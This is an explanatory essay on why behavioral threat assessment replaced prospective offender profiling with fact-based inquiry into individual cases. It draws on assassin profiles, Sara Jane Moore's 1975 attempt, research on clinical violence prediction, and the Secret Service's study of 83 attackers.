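# Why behavioral threat assessment gave up offender profiling for inquiry into the particular case

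## What a profile is and what a threat assessment is

Behavioral threat assessment is a method for preventing planned attacks on particular people, groups or places. Police units, schools and employers use it to identify people who may be preparing an attack, find out what they are doing and why, and lower the risk. The U.S. Secret Service, the federal agency that protects the president, developed the method in the 1990s from its research on assassins. The psychologist Robert Fein and the Secret Service agent Bryan Vossekuil led that work. They and their colleagues rejected one use of offender profiling, in which investigators compare a particular person with a composite of past attackers.

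An invented case shows the difference. A warehouse worker tells a colleague that their manager "will be sorry". The colleague reports the remark to the personnel office, which has to decide how to respond.

The office could ask whether the worker resembles past attackers. In the 1990s it would have found a ready-made profile. Borum, Fein and colleagues (1999) note in *Threat Assessment* that many writers on human resources described the "violent employee" as a white man in his mid-30s who keeps to himself. If the worker were a sociable man of 55, he would not fit that profile, and the office might drop the matter.

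Alternatively, the office could ask whether the worker is moving toward an attack, for example by buying a weapon or asking what time the manager leaves. It could also ask whether a disciplinary hearing or a divorce came before the remark, and whether the people who know him are worried about him. The answers may contradict the profile. The solitary man of 34 may have meant that he would file a grievance, while the sociable man of 55 may have a gun and the manager's home address. For Borum and colleagues, a threat assessment depends on this recent behavior rather than on what the subject "looks like".

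### Targeted violence

Threat assessment deals with targeted violence, in which the perpetrator chooses a target beforehand, so both can be identified before the attack. *Evaluating Risk for Targeted Violence in Schools* (Reddy, Borum and colleagues, 2001) treats the choice of target as the defining element. The target may escape injury or be one of several victims. It may also be a building, as in Timothy McVeigh's bombing of the Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City.

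The definition of targeted violence has changed. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995), in *Threat Assessment*, wrote that it could be opportunistic, arising when a situation permits it. The current definition, in the U.S. Secret Service's *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), a guide for state and local police, requires premeditation. It also includes locations as possible targets and generally excludes violence connected with other crime. It therefore covers a man who plans for weeks to shoot his former boss, but not a robber who shoots a shop assistant in a panic.

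Most violence is more ordinary. Reddy and colleagues cite figures that put an American student's odds of getting into a physical fight at school in 1996 at about 1 in 8. Researchers know a good deal about what raises the risk of such general aggression, and its frequency makes it easier to predict. But the same risk factors may not identify someone who is planning an attack. Reddy and colleagues describe work by the psychologist Dewey Cornell and his colleagues, who compared juveniles referred for evaluation after a homicide with juveniles referred after larceny. The homicide group was less likely to have earlier arrests, a mental health history or trouble adjusting to school. The comparison is only suggestive, because juvenile homicide covers much more than targeted violence, but it counts against the assumption that the most serious acts come from the youths with the longest records.

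This changes what the personnel office needs to know. A bar fight ten years ago may be evidence of the worker's temper, but it doesn't show whether he is now thinking of harming this manager and acting on those thoughts.

### Two kinds of profile

A retrospective profile describes the probable offender in a crime that has already happened. The FBI's Behavioral Science Unit developed the technique for use with crime scenes. Investigators infer the offender's likely age, personality and other characteristics from the evidence, then use the profile to narrow a list of suspects or open new lines of inquiry. By 2001, according to Reddy and colleagues, the technique had many anecdotal successes and limited empirical support.

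A prospective profile is a composite of past attackers that investigators compare with living people to judge who might attack in the future. The reasoning starts from a person, and the crime has not happened and may never happen. An organization can use the profile to search for people who have done nothing to attract attention, or to rate someone who has, like the warehouse worker. In both uses, whether a person raises concern depends on how closely they fit the composite.

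The field of threat assessment rejected only prospective profiling. Borum and colleagues accept that a profile may help police narrow the field of suspects after a crime. Many popular accounts confuse the two practices, partly because "profiling" refers to both, as well as to stopping drivers because of their race. As a result, prospective profiling benefits from the reputation of crime scene work, which is quite different. A detective who correctly infers that a killer drove a van, for example, has learned nothing about which van drivers will kill. Reddy and colleagues found no data showing that prospective profiling is valid for any type of crime.

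A prospective profile can be built from personality traits, clothes and habits just as well as from demographic facts. The U.S. Secret Service now gives a rather narrow account of the problem when it explains that threat assessment "is not profiling" by contrasting it with attention to gender, age, race or ethnicity. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a school administrator who worries about a student because he wears a black trench coat like those of the Columbine High School attackers. It would be far more informative to learn that the student has asked friends where he could get a gun, although this may look less typical of past attackers.

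The trench coat matches a profile. Asking about a gun may be attack-related behavior, meaning an act that prepares for an attack, such as choosing a target, obtaining a weapon or visiting the site. An investigator still has to find out why the student asked.

### Rare events and false positives

Much of the case against prospective profiles is statistical. A base rate is how common an event or kind of person is in the population examined. Fights in schools have a high base rate, while killings by co-workers in workplaces have a very low one.

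Suppose the personnel office of a large company compared every employee with its profile. The profile's sensitivity is the share of future attackers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless employees that it leaves unflagged. A false positive is a harmless person or event that a test flags as dangerous, such as a peaceable man in his mid-30s who eats lunch alone.

Borum and colleagues argue that profiles of rare attackers miss too many of them and flag too many harmless people. Lynette Fromme and Sara Jane Moore, for example, did not fit the image of the male assassin when each tried to kill President Ford in 1975. False alarms are the larger problem, because harmless people outnumber attackers so heavily that even a much better test would flag mostly harmless people.

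A low base rate is not a reason to ignore a particular case. Borum and colleagues write that if a worker threatens his supervisor's life, investigators cannot dismiss the threat merely because such killings hardly ever happen. Reddy and colleagues imagine a student who has recently acquired a weapon and has told several friends to stay away from the library at nine o'clock on Friday morning. The extreme rarity of school shootings would not reassure a sensible administrator in that situation.

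Inquiry into the particular case can be consistent with statistical reasoning. The base rate for all students is a poor guide to the few who have acquired a weapon and warned their friends about a time and place. Nobody had reliable figures for that group, so the administrator had to work from the facts at hand.

### Four ways of judging one person

Psychologists and courts already had ways other than prospective profiling and threat assessment to judge whether someone might become violent. The methods differ mostly in who or what reaches the conclusion.

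| Approach | How it works | In the case of the warehouse worker |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical judgment | A mental health professional interviews and evaluates the person, then relies on training and experience to reach a conclusion. | A psychologist meets him and forms an opinion of his state of mind and the risk. |
| Actuarial formula | An equation gives each risk factor a weight and combines them into an estimate of likelihood. | An analyst enters facts such as his age and criminal record, and the equation produces a score. |
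| Structured professional judgment | A trained person weighs a fixed list of researched factors without a scoring formula deciding the result. | An assessor works through the list, then decides how much each item matters in his case. |
| Threat assessment | Investigators do fact-based work to identify, assess and manage a person who may pose a threat to an identifiable target. | They speak to him and to people around him, check the accounts against one another, and plan how to lower the risk. |

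Borum and colleagues concede that, across many kinds of decision, formulas do as well as clinical judgment or better. They cite Mossman's 1994 review of 58 data sets on violence, in which formulas did better over periods of a year or more and about equally well over shorter ones. The founders of threat assessment still objected to using formulas for targeted violence, because there was no validated equation for the relevant population and there were too few past events to build one from.

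Reddy and colleagues regarded structured professional judgment, which they called guided professional judgment, as best practice for assessing general aggression. They thought it unsuitable for planned school attacks because, in 2001, researchers had not yet established which factors evaluators should assess. New studies could weaken that objection. The objection to formulas is harder to remove because such attacks remain rare.

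Advocates often say that profiling is inductive and threat assessment is deductive. The Texas School Safety Center's *Is Threat Assessment the same as profiling?* calls threat assessment "the antithesis of profiling" because profiling generalizes about an individual from high-risk groups, whereas threat assessment works from the facts about one person in one situation at one time. Reddy and colleagues draw the same distinction. The distinction is useful, but calling threat assessment "deductive" is an overstatement. The facts about the warehouse worker do not prove what he will do, and investigators know which facts to look for partly because researchers have studied groups of earlier attackers. Threat assessment uses that research to decide what to ask about a person but, unlike prospective profiling, does not use it to answer those questions.

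### Making a threat and posing a threat

The worker's remark is one of the facts, and it is easy to give it too much weight or too little. A person makes a threat by expressing an intent to do harm, and poses a threat by behaving in ways that further a plan to do harm, whether or not they have made one. Angry people say things for many reasons, often just to vent. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden observed in 1995 that some people who make threats eventually pose them, that many do not, and that some people who pose threats never make any.

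The main evidence came from Secret Service research. In *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, Fein and Vossekuil (1998) report on 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans or come close to doing so. None of the 43 who carried out an attack had directly threatened the target beforehand. However, about two-thirds of the 83 had said or written things, for instance to relatives or friends or in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack.

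These figures need some care because a study of attackers and near-attackers leaves out people whom the police stopped soon after a threat. Fein and Vossekuil also warn investigators not to ignore threats. A warehouse manager is a very different target from a president, since the worker sees him every day and may say things to his face. The figures do support a low threshold for looking into a case. If a worker says "He will be sorry" to a colleague, that is enough reason to begin an inquiry but very little reason to conclude that the worker is dangerous.

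### Predicting an attack and preventing one

An assessor trying to predict an attack succeeds by being right about who will become violent, while one trying to prevent an attack succeeds if nobody gets hurt, and may never learn whether the person would have acted. Reddy and colleagues argue that aiming for prevention makes milder responses available. A school that asks only whether a student is dangerous will naturally turn to punishment, but if it asks what would make violence less likely, it can offer counseling or find the student a mentor without first proving that he would have attacked anyone.

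The Secret Service's 2024 guide applies this reasoning to a case much like the warehouse worker's. A family tells the police that a relative is increasingly angry at the boss who fired him, blames the boss for his divorce and talks of having nothing left to lose. He has committed no crime. The police therefore focus mainly on gathering information and managing the risk, and pursue prosecution in parallel if they learn of an offense.

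Prevention still requires forecasts. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden ask investigators to judge whether an attack appears more or less likely and how close the subject is to attempting one. It also produces false positives, because a low threshold brings many harmless people to official attention. Much depends on how those people are treated, since a conversation and an offer of help would hurt a harmless worker far less than dismissal or a police record. The emphasis on prevention also makes the method hard to evaluate, because an attack that never happens leaves little to count. The Secret Service advises police leaders to expect that success may be difficult to measure with data.

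### Who gave up profiles, and when

Between about 1995 and 2002, the Secret Service abandoned prospective profiles as a way to find or rate future attackers, as did the FBI and the U.S. Department of Education in their advice to schools. The change was more complete in this official guidance than in practice as a whole.

The dates are approximate because the agencies changed their approach at different times. In 1998 Fein and Vossekuil listed the profile of "the assassin" among the myths about assassination. In September 1999 the FBI's *Law Enforcement Bulletin* still carried a profile of the school shooter. The FBI released *The School Shooter* in September 2000, and the Secret Service and the Department of Education followed in May 2002 with a joint guide, *Threat Assessment in Schools* (Fein, Vossekuil and colleagues, 2002).

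Even the FBI's report included advice that a school in a hurry could use as a checklist for profiling students. Portner (2000) wrote in *Education Week* that the FBI repeatedly warned educators against matching students to a list of predetermined characteristics, but also urged them to watch for students who were preoccupied with violence, familiar with weapons and ostracized by their peers.

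## 1960s to 1990s: danger treated as a fixed trait of a person

For much of the 1960s and 1970s, American researchers who wanted to prevent violence tried to identify the kind of person who would commit it. Psychiatrists assembled profiles of the presidential assassin, and FBI agents later profiled sexual murderers. Other psychiatrists told courts and hospitals which prisoners and patients were "dangerous". All of these experts assumed that danger was a fixed part of a person's character that a trained observer could detect. By the late 1990s, researchers had tested the experts' judgments, and many researchers had changed what they meant by risk.

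### The composite assassin

The murder of President Kennedy in 1963 prompted a series of psychiatric papers on the men who attack presidents. Some of the earliest research covered people who had threatened a president or come to the White House demanding to see him, but left out those who had tried to kill one. Alfred Weisz and Robert Taylor studied the attackers themselves in "American Presidential Assassinations" (1969). Reddy and colleagues cite their paper for the profile that experts most widely accepted in 1975. The profile described a man between 20 and 40, of slight build, born overseas, unemployed and a loner, with delusions of grandeur or persecution.

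President Johnson set up a national commission on violence in June 1968, after the murder of Robert Kennedy. Kirkham, Levy and Crotty directed its research on assassination and wrote a staff report of nearly 600 pages (1969). Their task force studied 81 attacks on presidents, members of Congress, governors, mayors and other officeholders, and repeatedly found that the motive was fanatical devotion to a cause or revenge for a slight.

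In *To Establish Justice, to Insure Domestic Tranquility* (1969), the National Commission on the Causes and Prevention of Violence used the presidential cases to list attributes that one might have expected in 1968 of the next assassin. He would come from a broken home, with an absent or unresponsive father, and either he or his parents would be foreign-born. He would be white, slight, withdrawn, unsuccessful with women and unable to hold a job in the last year or so. He would be a zealot for a cause but not belong to an organized movement, and he would use a handgun while the president was among crowds. The commission published this list in December 1969, when it already knew who had shot Robert Kennedy the year before.

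Nine men had attacked a president by then, in eight incidents, and several did not fit the profile. An agent looking for a man born overseas would have dismissed all four who killed a president, since John Wilkes Booth, Charles Guiteau, Leon Czolgosz and Lee Harvey Oswald were born in the United States. The Commission had widened this trait to include men with foreign-born parents, but Guiteau and Oswald still fell outside it. Oswald also differed from the profile in using a rifle.

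A more serious weakness was that nobody had compared the attackers with people who had never attacked anyone, and almost all lonely, unemployed men are harmless. The commissioners partly conceded this when they wrote that the personal attributes appear in "many valuable, trustworthy citizens". Even so, five years later Hassel (1974), in *Political Assassin*, again described the country's assassins as white, short, slight, between 24 and 40, and neurotic or psychotic.

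### Sara Jane Moore against the profile

On September 22, 1975, Sara Jane Moore fired a single shot at President Ford outside a San Francisco hotel. A bystander, Oliver Sipple, grabbed her arm and the bullet missed. Lynette Fromme had pointed a pistol at Ford in Sacramento 17 days earlier. Reddy and colleagues compared Moore with the profile and found that she differed from it on every point.

| The profile | Moore in 1975 |
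|---|---|
| Male | Female |
| Aged 20 to 40 | Mid-40s |
| Slight build | Stocky |
| Born overseas | Born in the United States |
| Unemployed | Employed full time as an accountant |
| A loner | Had been married and had a son |
| Delusions of grandeur or persecution | No history of delusions |

The first four rows are hard to dispute, but the others are less secure. The University of Illinois Library's *An Infamous 50th Anniversary Just Passed* describes Moore's bookkeeping for a food charity as volunteer work and her informing for the FBI as a source of income. A marriage doesn't rule out isolation. The Associated Press, in *Sara Jane Moore, who tried to assassinate President Gerald Ford in 1975* (2025), reports several failed marriages and cites a biographer who said she had abandoned her children.

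The row on Moore's mental state is the most doubtful. The judge who accepted her guilty plea had read a psychiatric report that described a "hysterical personality disorder" and a 25-year history of mental illness, according to Time's *Trials*. Her lawyers had been preparing an insanity defense, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Once notorious, now footnotes*. None of this amounts to a diagnosis of delusions. But Moore told an interviewer in 1982 that she had expected to die once people learned she was an informant. A psychiatrist might have read that as a delusion of persecution or as a reasonable fear.

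The traits were so loose that almost anyone could fit them after the event. Someone determined to make Moore fit could claim as many as three of the seven, and commentators found others. Time's *Security* quoted Marvin Wolfgang, a sociologist who had helped direct the commission's research, on the type of man who becomes an assassin. The magazine added that such a man, rejected by his parents, will probably seek reassurance in a larger paternalistic group like the military. It then counted both women as examples of an "otherwise male pattern" because Moore had served in the Women's Army Corps and Fromme had belonged to Charles Manson's "family".

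The profile was a better fit for John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan in 1981. Pringle, in *Hinckley fits classic profile of assassins*, reported that psychiatrists were astonished at how closely the 25-year-old drifter matched their stereotype, which by then included having an elder brother. One of them, Lawrence Freedman, warned against making too much of the brother because there were so few examples, and thought that failure in work or love was a better sign. Hinckley fit the profile, but so did a great many other young men who had an elder brother and no steady job or girlfriend.

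Moore's actions in the two days before the shooting were much more informative than her resemblance to anyone. Time's *The Shooting* describes them. On Saturday evening she telephoned Jack O'Shea, a San Francisco police inspector, said she was going to Stanford to test "the system", and asked whether he could have her arrested. O'Shea knew that Ford was due to speak at Stanford the next day and that Moore had a gun. He called the FBI and then told a Secret Service agent what she had said. On Sunday police officers found an unloaded revolver and eleven cartridges in her purse, confiscated the gun and cited her for a misdemeanor.

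Secret Service agents interviewed her that night and let her go. On Monday morning she bought another revolver and, Time reports, asked the seller whether the cartridges would "do the job". She fired it at Ford the same day.

The evidence does not establish that the profile led to the agents' decision. The Secret Service told Time only that Moore had not been of enough "protection interest" to justify surveillance. San Francisco police believed the agents had accepted her explanation that she needed a gun in case the radicals she had informed on came after her. Her work for the FBI apparently reassured them as well, and she seemed to have no motive. The agents had spoken to Moore herself and had good information from O'Shea, but they still misjudged her. Her case counts heavily against screening people by their resemblance to earlier assassins. It also shows that an individual inquiry can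 fail when investigators accept a plausible story and stop watching.

### From the crime scene to the offender

The FBI's crime scene profiles were retrospective. John Douglas and Robert Ressler of the Bureau's Behavioral Science Unit, with Ann Burgess and Carol Hartman, set out the method's six stages in "Criminal Profiling from Crime Scene Analysis" (1986).

1. Investigators collect the photographs, the autopsy report, the first police reports and an account of the victim's life and habits.
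2. The profiler sorts this material by the type of killing, the killer's apparent intent, how exposed the victim was, how much risk the killer took, and the time and place.
3. The profiler reconstructs what happened. A planned and controlled crime counts as "organized" and a chaotic one as "disorganized". The profiler also considers the motive and whether the killer rearranged the scene to mislead the police.
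4. The profiler writes a description of the likely offender, including his age, appearance, habits, work and relationship to the victim, and checks it against the evidence.
5. Detectives use the description in their inquiries. If they find new evidence that contradicts it, the profiler revises it.
6. After an arrest, the profiler compares the suspect with the description.

Douglas and colleagues illustrated the method with the murder of a young woman on the roof of her apartment building. The killer had used things she was carrying, which suggested that he had come without a weapon or a plan. He had also stayed a long time where a neighbor might have walked in, suggesting that he felt at home there. The profilers advised the police to look for a man who lived or worked in the building or knew it well. Detectives eventually arrested a man whose father lived there.

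To make inferences of this kind, a profiler has to assume that an offender's character shows in the way he commits a crime, and that people who commit similar crimes are similar in other respects. This assumption is explicit in the standard definitions of profiling collected in *The personality paradox in offender profiling*, one of which refers to people "with personality traits that parallel traits of others who have committed similar offences".

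Andreas Mokros and Laurence Alison tested the assumption in 2002 using the records of 100 British men who had raped strangers. Men who had committed the crime in similar ways were no more alike in age, social circumstances or criminal record than men who had committed it differently. The study covered only one type of crime, but police forces often asked for profiles in such cases.

Offender profiling needed little change to be applied to future crimes. FBI agents had already interviewed 36 imprisoned sexual murderers to learn what such men had in common. In the 1990s, writers on workplace violence and school shootings used shared characteristics of this kind to compile profiles of likely future offenders.

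Using a profile before any crime has happened removes two safeguards. A detective investigating a murder knows that somebody committed it, so even a rough description may usefully shorten the list of suspects. Later evidence, such as a fingerprint or an alibi, can clear the innocent people who remain on the list. Before a crime, the list may contain no future killer, and there is no such evidence to clear anyone.

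### Tests of the profilers

Researchers have mostly tested profilers on solved cases, so that they can compare the profiles with the real offender. In *Criminal Personality Profiling*, Pinizzotto and Finkel (1990) gave material from two closed police cases, a sex offense and a homicide, to ten trained profilers, six detectives, six clinical psychologists and six students. The participants wrote profiles, answered questions about the offender and tried to pick him out from written descriptions of several suspects.

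In Pinizzotto and Finkel's study, the profilers wrote more detailed profiles than the other groups in both cases. They clearly outscored those groups on questions about the actual offender in the sex offense, but not in the homicide. The study found little sign that profilers reasoned differently from the other groups. With ten profilers and two cases, the result could have depended a good deal on which cases the researchers chose.

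Richard Kocsis and his colleagues widened the comparison in *Expertise in Psychological Profiling* (2000). They tested professional profilers, police officers, psychologists, university students and self-declared psychics on a closed murder case. Another group described a typical murderer without knowing anything about the case, to show how accurate a stereotype alone would be. The profilers did best overall, but only five took part. The psychics seemed to offer little beyond the stereotype. *Validities and Abilities*, a critique of Kocsis's experiments, argued that conceptual and methodological flaws undermined his conclusions about profilers' skill.

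In "Taking Stock of Criminal Profiling" (2007), Brent Snook and colleagues reviewed 130 articles and concluded that writers on profiling relied largely on common sense to justify it. They then combined the results of the few experiments. Profilers and experienced investigators, analyzed as one group, were marginally better than other people at describing the offender overall, but no better on any particular kind of characteristic, such as his appearance or social history. When the analysis included only self-described profilers, they did better than other people on most kinds of characteristic, but not on the offender's behavior during the crime.

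These results are more favorable to profilers than critics sometimes suggest, though they come from a handful of experiments with very few profilers. In 2018, Bryanna Fox and David Farrington reviewed 426 publications from four decades and found that the statistical methods had improved considerably but good evaluations were still scarce. The most encouraging evidence concerned case linkage, in which analysts judge whether the same person committed several crimes. Analysts can link two burglaries without a theory of the burglar's personality. The experiments on profiles also did not test whether anyone could recognize a future offender.

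### The Baxstrom patients

Psychiatrists claimed to recognize future offenders, and the law gave them power to act on that claim. In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court unintentionally created a test of their judgment. New York had kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a hospital for the criminally insane after his prison sentence ended. In *Baxstrom v. Herold*, the Court ruled that the state had denied him equal protection by not giving him the jury review it offered other people facing civil commitment. New York then moved 967 patients in his position from its two maximum-security hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals.

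Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed these patients for four years and described the results in *Careers of the Criminally Insane* (1974). About 20 percent assaulted someone, in the hospital or after leaving it, and fewer than 3 percent returned to a maximum-security hospital. If keeping each patient in maximum security amounted to a prediction of violence, that prediction was wrong about four times in five.

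The state had kept the patients as a group, and some of them may have stayed through habit or caution, without any psychiatrist having predicted that they would attack someone. They were also 47 years old on average, which is past the age at which most people commit violence. The study is strong evidence that New York was locking up many people who did not need maximum security, but weaker evidence about how well a psychiatrist can judge one patient after a careful examination.

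Harry Kozol and his colleagues in Massachusetts came closer to testing that. They examined male offenders at length, advised on whether to release them, and checked what the released men did over about five years. Of the 49 men the courts released against their advice, 17 (35 percent) committed another serious assault. Of the 386 men whose release they had supported, 31 (8 percent) did.

Critics and defenders of psychiatric prediction could both cite these figures. About two-thirds of the men the team considered dangerous committed no known serious assault, and many of them would have stayed locked up if the courts had followed the team's advice. Yet the men considered dangerous were more than four times as likely to attack someone as the men the team had cleared.

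The psychologist John Monahan drew together the early studies in *The Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (1981). He wrote that, on the best evidence then available, psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one out of three predictions of violence over several years. The people concerned were mentally ill, lived in institutions and had been violent before, so violence should have been comparatively easy to predict. Monahan still thought clinicians could improve. Borum and colleagues recount that he advised them to identify the statistical risk factors in a case and to start from the base rate for similar people before making any adjustment.

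In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), a Texas death penalty case, the American Psychiatric Association cited his figure to the Supreme Court, saying that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence were wrong about two times in three. The Court observed that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and allowed them to testify about future violence.

### Undercounted violence and better than chance

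By 1988 Monahan himself had doubts about the early studies, and Borum and colleagues describe two of his criticisms. Researchers had measured violence poorly, usually missing any that did not reach official records. If a psychiatrist correctly predicted that a patient would be violent, and the patient hit his wife but nobody called the police, the prediction would count as a false positive. The samples were also incomplete. Studies of released patients left out the easiest cases, because the people clinicians worried about most, and agreed on most, stayed in the hospital.

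Later research showed how large the undercount could be. In 1998, Steadman, Monahan and colleagues reported on about a thousand patients followed for a year after discharge from psychiatric hospitals. Official records alone showed that about 4.5 percent had been violent. When the researchers also interviewed the patients and people who knew them, the figure rose to about 27.5 percent. A study that relied on official records could therefore count many correct predictions of violence as errors.

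The other problem was that the share of correct warnings depends on how common violence is in the group as well as on the forecaster's skill. Suppose a clinician correctly identifies 70 percent of the patients who will be violent and 80 percent of those who will not, and assesses 1,000 patients in each of two hospitals.

| | Hospital where 10% become violent | Hospital where 40% become violent |
|---|---|---|
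| Violent patients whom the clinician flags | 70 of 100 | 280 of 400 |
| Harmless patients whom the clinician flags | 180 of 900 | 120 of 600 |
| Share of flagged patients who become violent | 28% | 70% |

The clinician is equally skilled in both hospitals, but is wrong about most flagged patients in the first and right about most in the second. Even in the first hospital, a flagged patient is nearly three times as likely to become violent as the average patient there. A forecast that is wrong two times in three can therefore be much better than guessing.

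The psychiatrist Douglas Mossman dealt with this problem in his 1994 review of 58 data sets from 44 published studies. He used a method from signal detection that varies the threshold for raising an alarm and plots, at each setting, the share of violent people flagged against the share of harmless people flagged. The area under the curve does not depend on the base rate. It equals the chance that the forecaster would rate a randomly chosen violent person above a randomly chosen harmless one, so a coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

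In Mossman's analysis, clinicians predicted violence clearly better than chance. Given one person who became violent and one who did not, they would have rated the violent person as the higher risk about two times in three. Over the long term, past behavior alone predicted violence better than clinical judgment did, and so did formulas. Borum and colleagues point out that formulas are also more consistent, because the same facts always give the same answer, whereas two clinicians may disagree.

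Charles Lidz, Edward Mulvey and William Gardner had already found, in a study with better measurement, that clinicians had modest skill at predicting violence. Their 1993 study compared 357 patients at a psychiatric emergency department whom staff worried might become violent with 357 similar patients who had not raised that concern. Over six months, 53 percent of the first group and 36 percent of the second were violent. The staff predicted violence better than chance for men but not for women, whose violence they underestimated.

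So the pessimism of 1981 went too far, and psychiatrists could tell more violent groups from less violent ones. That did not settle whether their judgments were accurate enough to justify confining a particular person, since nearly half of the patients who had worried the staff did not become violent, and more than a third of the other patients did.

### From a dangerous person to a changing risk

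The research changed the concept of dangerousness as well as the methods. Borum and colleagues describe the older view of dangerousness as dispositional, static and dichotomous. In that view, it was located in the individual, did not change, and was either present or absent. By the late 1990s most specialists treated risk as contextual, dynamic and continuous, meaning that it depends on circumstances, can rise or fall, and comes in degrees.

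Moore's case shows the problem with treating dangerousness as a fixed trait. It would mean she was as dangerous on Sunday night, when she had no gun, as on Monday, when she had a new one and Ford was in the city. A psychiatrist who had studied her for a month might have learned a great deal about her personality without learning anything about her circumstances on Monday. The political scientist James Clarke studied 17 assassins and would-be assassins of presidents, and similarly argued in *Identifying Potential Assassins* (1989) that the situation may provide more useful clues to short-term danger than formulas or clinical examination.

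The older view was partly right. Mossman had found that past behavior, which a person cannot change, was among the best long-term predictors of violence. People do differ in how readily they become violent, and some of those differences last for decades. The newer concept allows for this by treating lasting traits as one influence among several. But an assessment of something changeable soon goes out of date and has to be repeated.

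### Heilbrun's two models

A fixed fact about a person can be an excellent predictor of danger and still offer no way to reduce it, so the right assessment depends on how it will be used. In "Prediction Versus Management Models Relevant to Risk Assessment" (1997), the psychologist Kirk Heilbrun argued that experts had been treating predicting risk and managing it as one task, and that the legal decision should determine which of the two an assessor takes on.

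| | Prediction model | Management model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate as accurately as possible whether, or how probably, a person will be violent | To reduce the chance that the person will be violent |
| Factors needed | Any that improve the estimate, including fixed ones such as past violence | Mainly those that can change, such as drinking, untreated symptoms or access to a weapon |
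| Suitable legal decision | A single decision after which the court has little or no further control over the case | A decision after which a court or agency keeps some control, such as conditional release or probation |
| Work after the assessment | Little or none | Treatment, supervision and repeated assessment |

Texas law required the jurors in *Barefoot* to decide whether the defendant would probably commit further violence. They would never see the case again, and advice on how to make him safer would not have answered their question. They needed an accurate prediction, so the error rate mattered a great deal.

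A judge who releases a patient on conditions can order treatment, forbid alcohol, require regular visits to a clinic and send the patient back to the hospital if things go badly. A report that gives only a probability of violence would do little to help the judge choose the conditions. Suppose the patient has three old convictions for assault and has recently started drinking again. The convictions may be the best reason to expect another assault, but no clinic can treat them. The clinic would obviously work on the drinking, even though it may add only a little to the forecast.

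Most decisions require some of each, since a court has to know roughly how great the risk is before it can decide how much supervision is reasonable, but the balance varies. The agents who interviewed Moore on Sunday night had to decide what to do about her until Ford left California, not whether she was a dangerous person. One option was to have someone follow her for a day.

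## 1992 to 1999: the Secret Service study of 83 attackers and would-be attackers

American police officers and private guards deal every year with thousands of people who show an unusual or inappropriate interest in a public figure, and very few of those people attack anyone. In the early 1990s, the agents who had to identify the dangerous ones had little research to help them. Fein and Vossekuil observed that scholars had written much about assassination but little about how assassins think and behave before an attack. They studied that thinking and behavior in the Exceptional Case Study Project, which began in 1992 and took five years. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the U.S. Department of Justice, supported the work, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons helped with records and interviews.

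### Four cases in 18 months

The idea for the study went back to the mid-1980s, when Fein was already working with the Secret Service. In KUNC's 2011 radio report *Fame Through Assassination*, he recalls that four people tried to kill President Reagan or Vice President Bush within 18 months. Two brought weapons to public events, and the authorities intercepted the other two beforehand. Prosecutors pursued all four cases, which got little press coverage. Two of the people were convicted and two were sent to psychiatric facilities. Secret Service leaders decided they needed to know more about how such people behave.

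The researchers had not rejected profiling when they began the study, and a better profile was one possible result. Jeremy Travis, the director of the National Institute of Justice, wrote in a preface to Fein and Vossekuil's guide that the study's purpose was to examine the lives of assassins "to determine any common traits". The researchers thought that shared characteristics, thoughts or behaviors might help officers recognize the next attacker.

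The study was also meant more for investigators than for scientists. Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues explain in *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts* that it concentrated on information an investigator could discover before an attack. With this practical aim, the researchers studied people who had attacked or come close, and did not recruit a comparison group of people who had not.

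### Eighty-three people and seven questions

Fein and Vossekuil looked for everyone known to have attacked, or approached in order to attack, a prominent person in the United States between 1949 and 1996 because of that person's prominence. They found 83 people and 74 incidents. Sixty-seven people acted alone, one of them twice, and the other 16 took part in six group attacks. The researchers called the 40 who had not carried out an attack "near-lethal approachers", meaning people caught with a weapon near a possible victim.

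Official summaries differ slightly. The U.S. Secret Service's *National Threat Assessment Center*, a web page about its research unit, gives 73 incidents ending in 1995. Both versions give 83 people, and the discrepancy is too small to matter here.

For each case, the researchers collected investigative reports, court files and medical records. They also visited subjects in prison and told these men and women that they were among the few experts on such attacks. Most said they would be glad to talk. *Public Figure Attacks in the United States, 1995–2015* (Meloy and Amman, 2016) puts the number interviewed at more than 20. Prisoners may misremember or flatter themselves, and Randy Borum, who worked on the project, told KUNC that attackers often decide to act first and come up with a justification afterward. The researchers could check some of what they heard against the records.

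They organized the work around seven questions:

1. How did these people arrive at the idea of assassination, and how did they move from the idea to action?
2. What were their motives?
3. How did they select their targets?
4. How did they plan their attacks?
5. What did they communicate to anyone beforehand?
6. What part did symptoms of mental illness play?
7. Did particular experiences in their lives affect their interest in assassination or their behavior?

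None of these questions is about age, sex or build, but the researchers also recorded background details and could compare them with the idea of a typical assassin.

### Men and women aged 16 to 73

The 83 people ranged in age from 16 to 73, included women as well as men, and had varied jobs and marital histories. Almost half had attended college or graduate school. Few had been arrested for a violent crime or a crime involving a weapon, and few had served time in a state or federal prison. Fein and Vossekuil concluded that attackers do not fit any single descriptive or demographic profile, or even a set of profiles.

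That conclusion is right about profiles, but it can make the subjects seem more varied than they were. Meloy and Amman report that 86 percent were male and that their average age was 35. Since there are about as many men as women, a man was roughly six times as likely as a woman to appear in the study. Sex was therefore strongly related to assassination, but knowing this was of little use to an agent because almost all men are harmless.

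The findings on mental illness are harder to interpret. Fein and Vossekuil called it a myth that assassination is a product of mental illness, and wrote that illness only rarely played a key role. But according to KUNC, 44 percent of the subjects had a history of depression, 43 percent had a history of delusional ideas and 21 percent had heard voices. The paper *Fixated Threat Assessment Centre* adds that 61 percent had a history of psychiatric problems, and cites the same study as evidence that most attackers are mentally ill.

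The two sides are partly answering different questions. Delusions were surely much more common among the 83 than among Americans in general. But Fein and Vossekuil wanted to know whether illness had caused the attack, and they found that few delusional ideas led directly to one. A badly depressed man, for example, may still be right that shooting at a president will make him famous. Most of the mentally ill subjects could still plan and carry out an attack.

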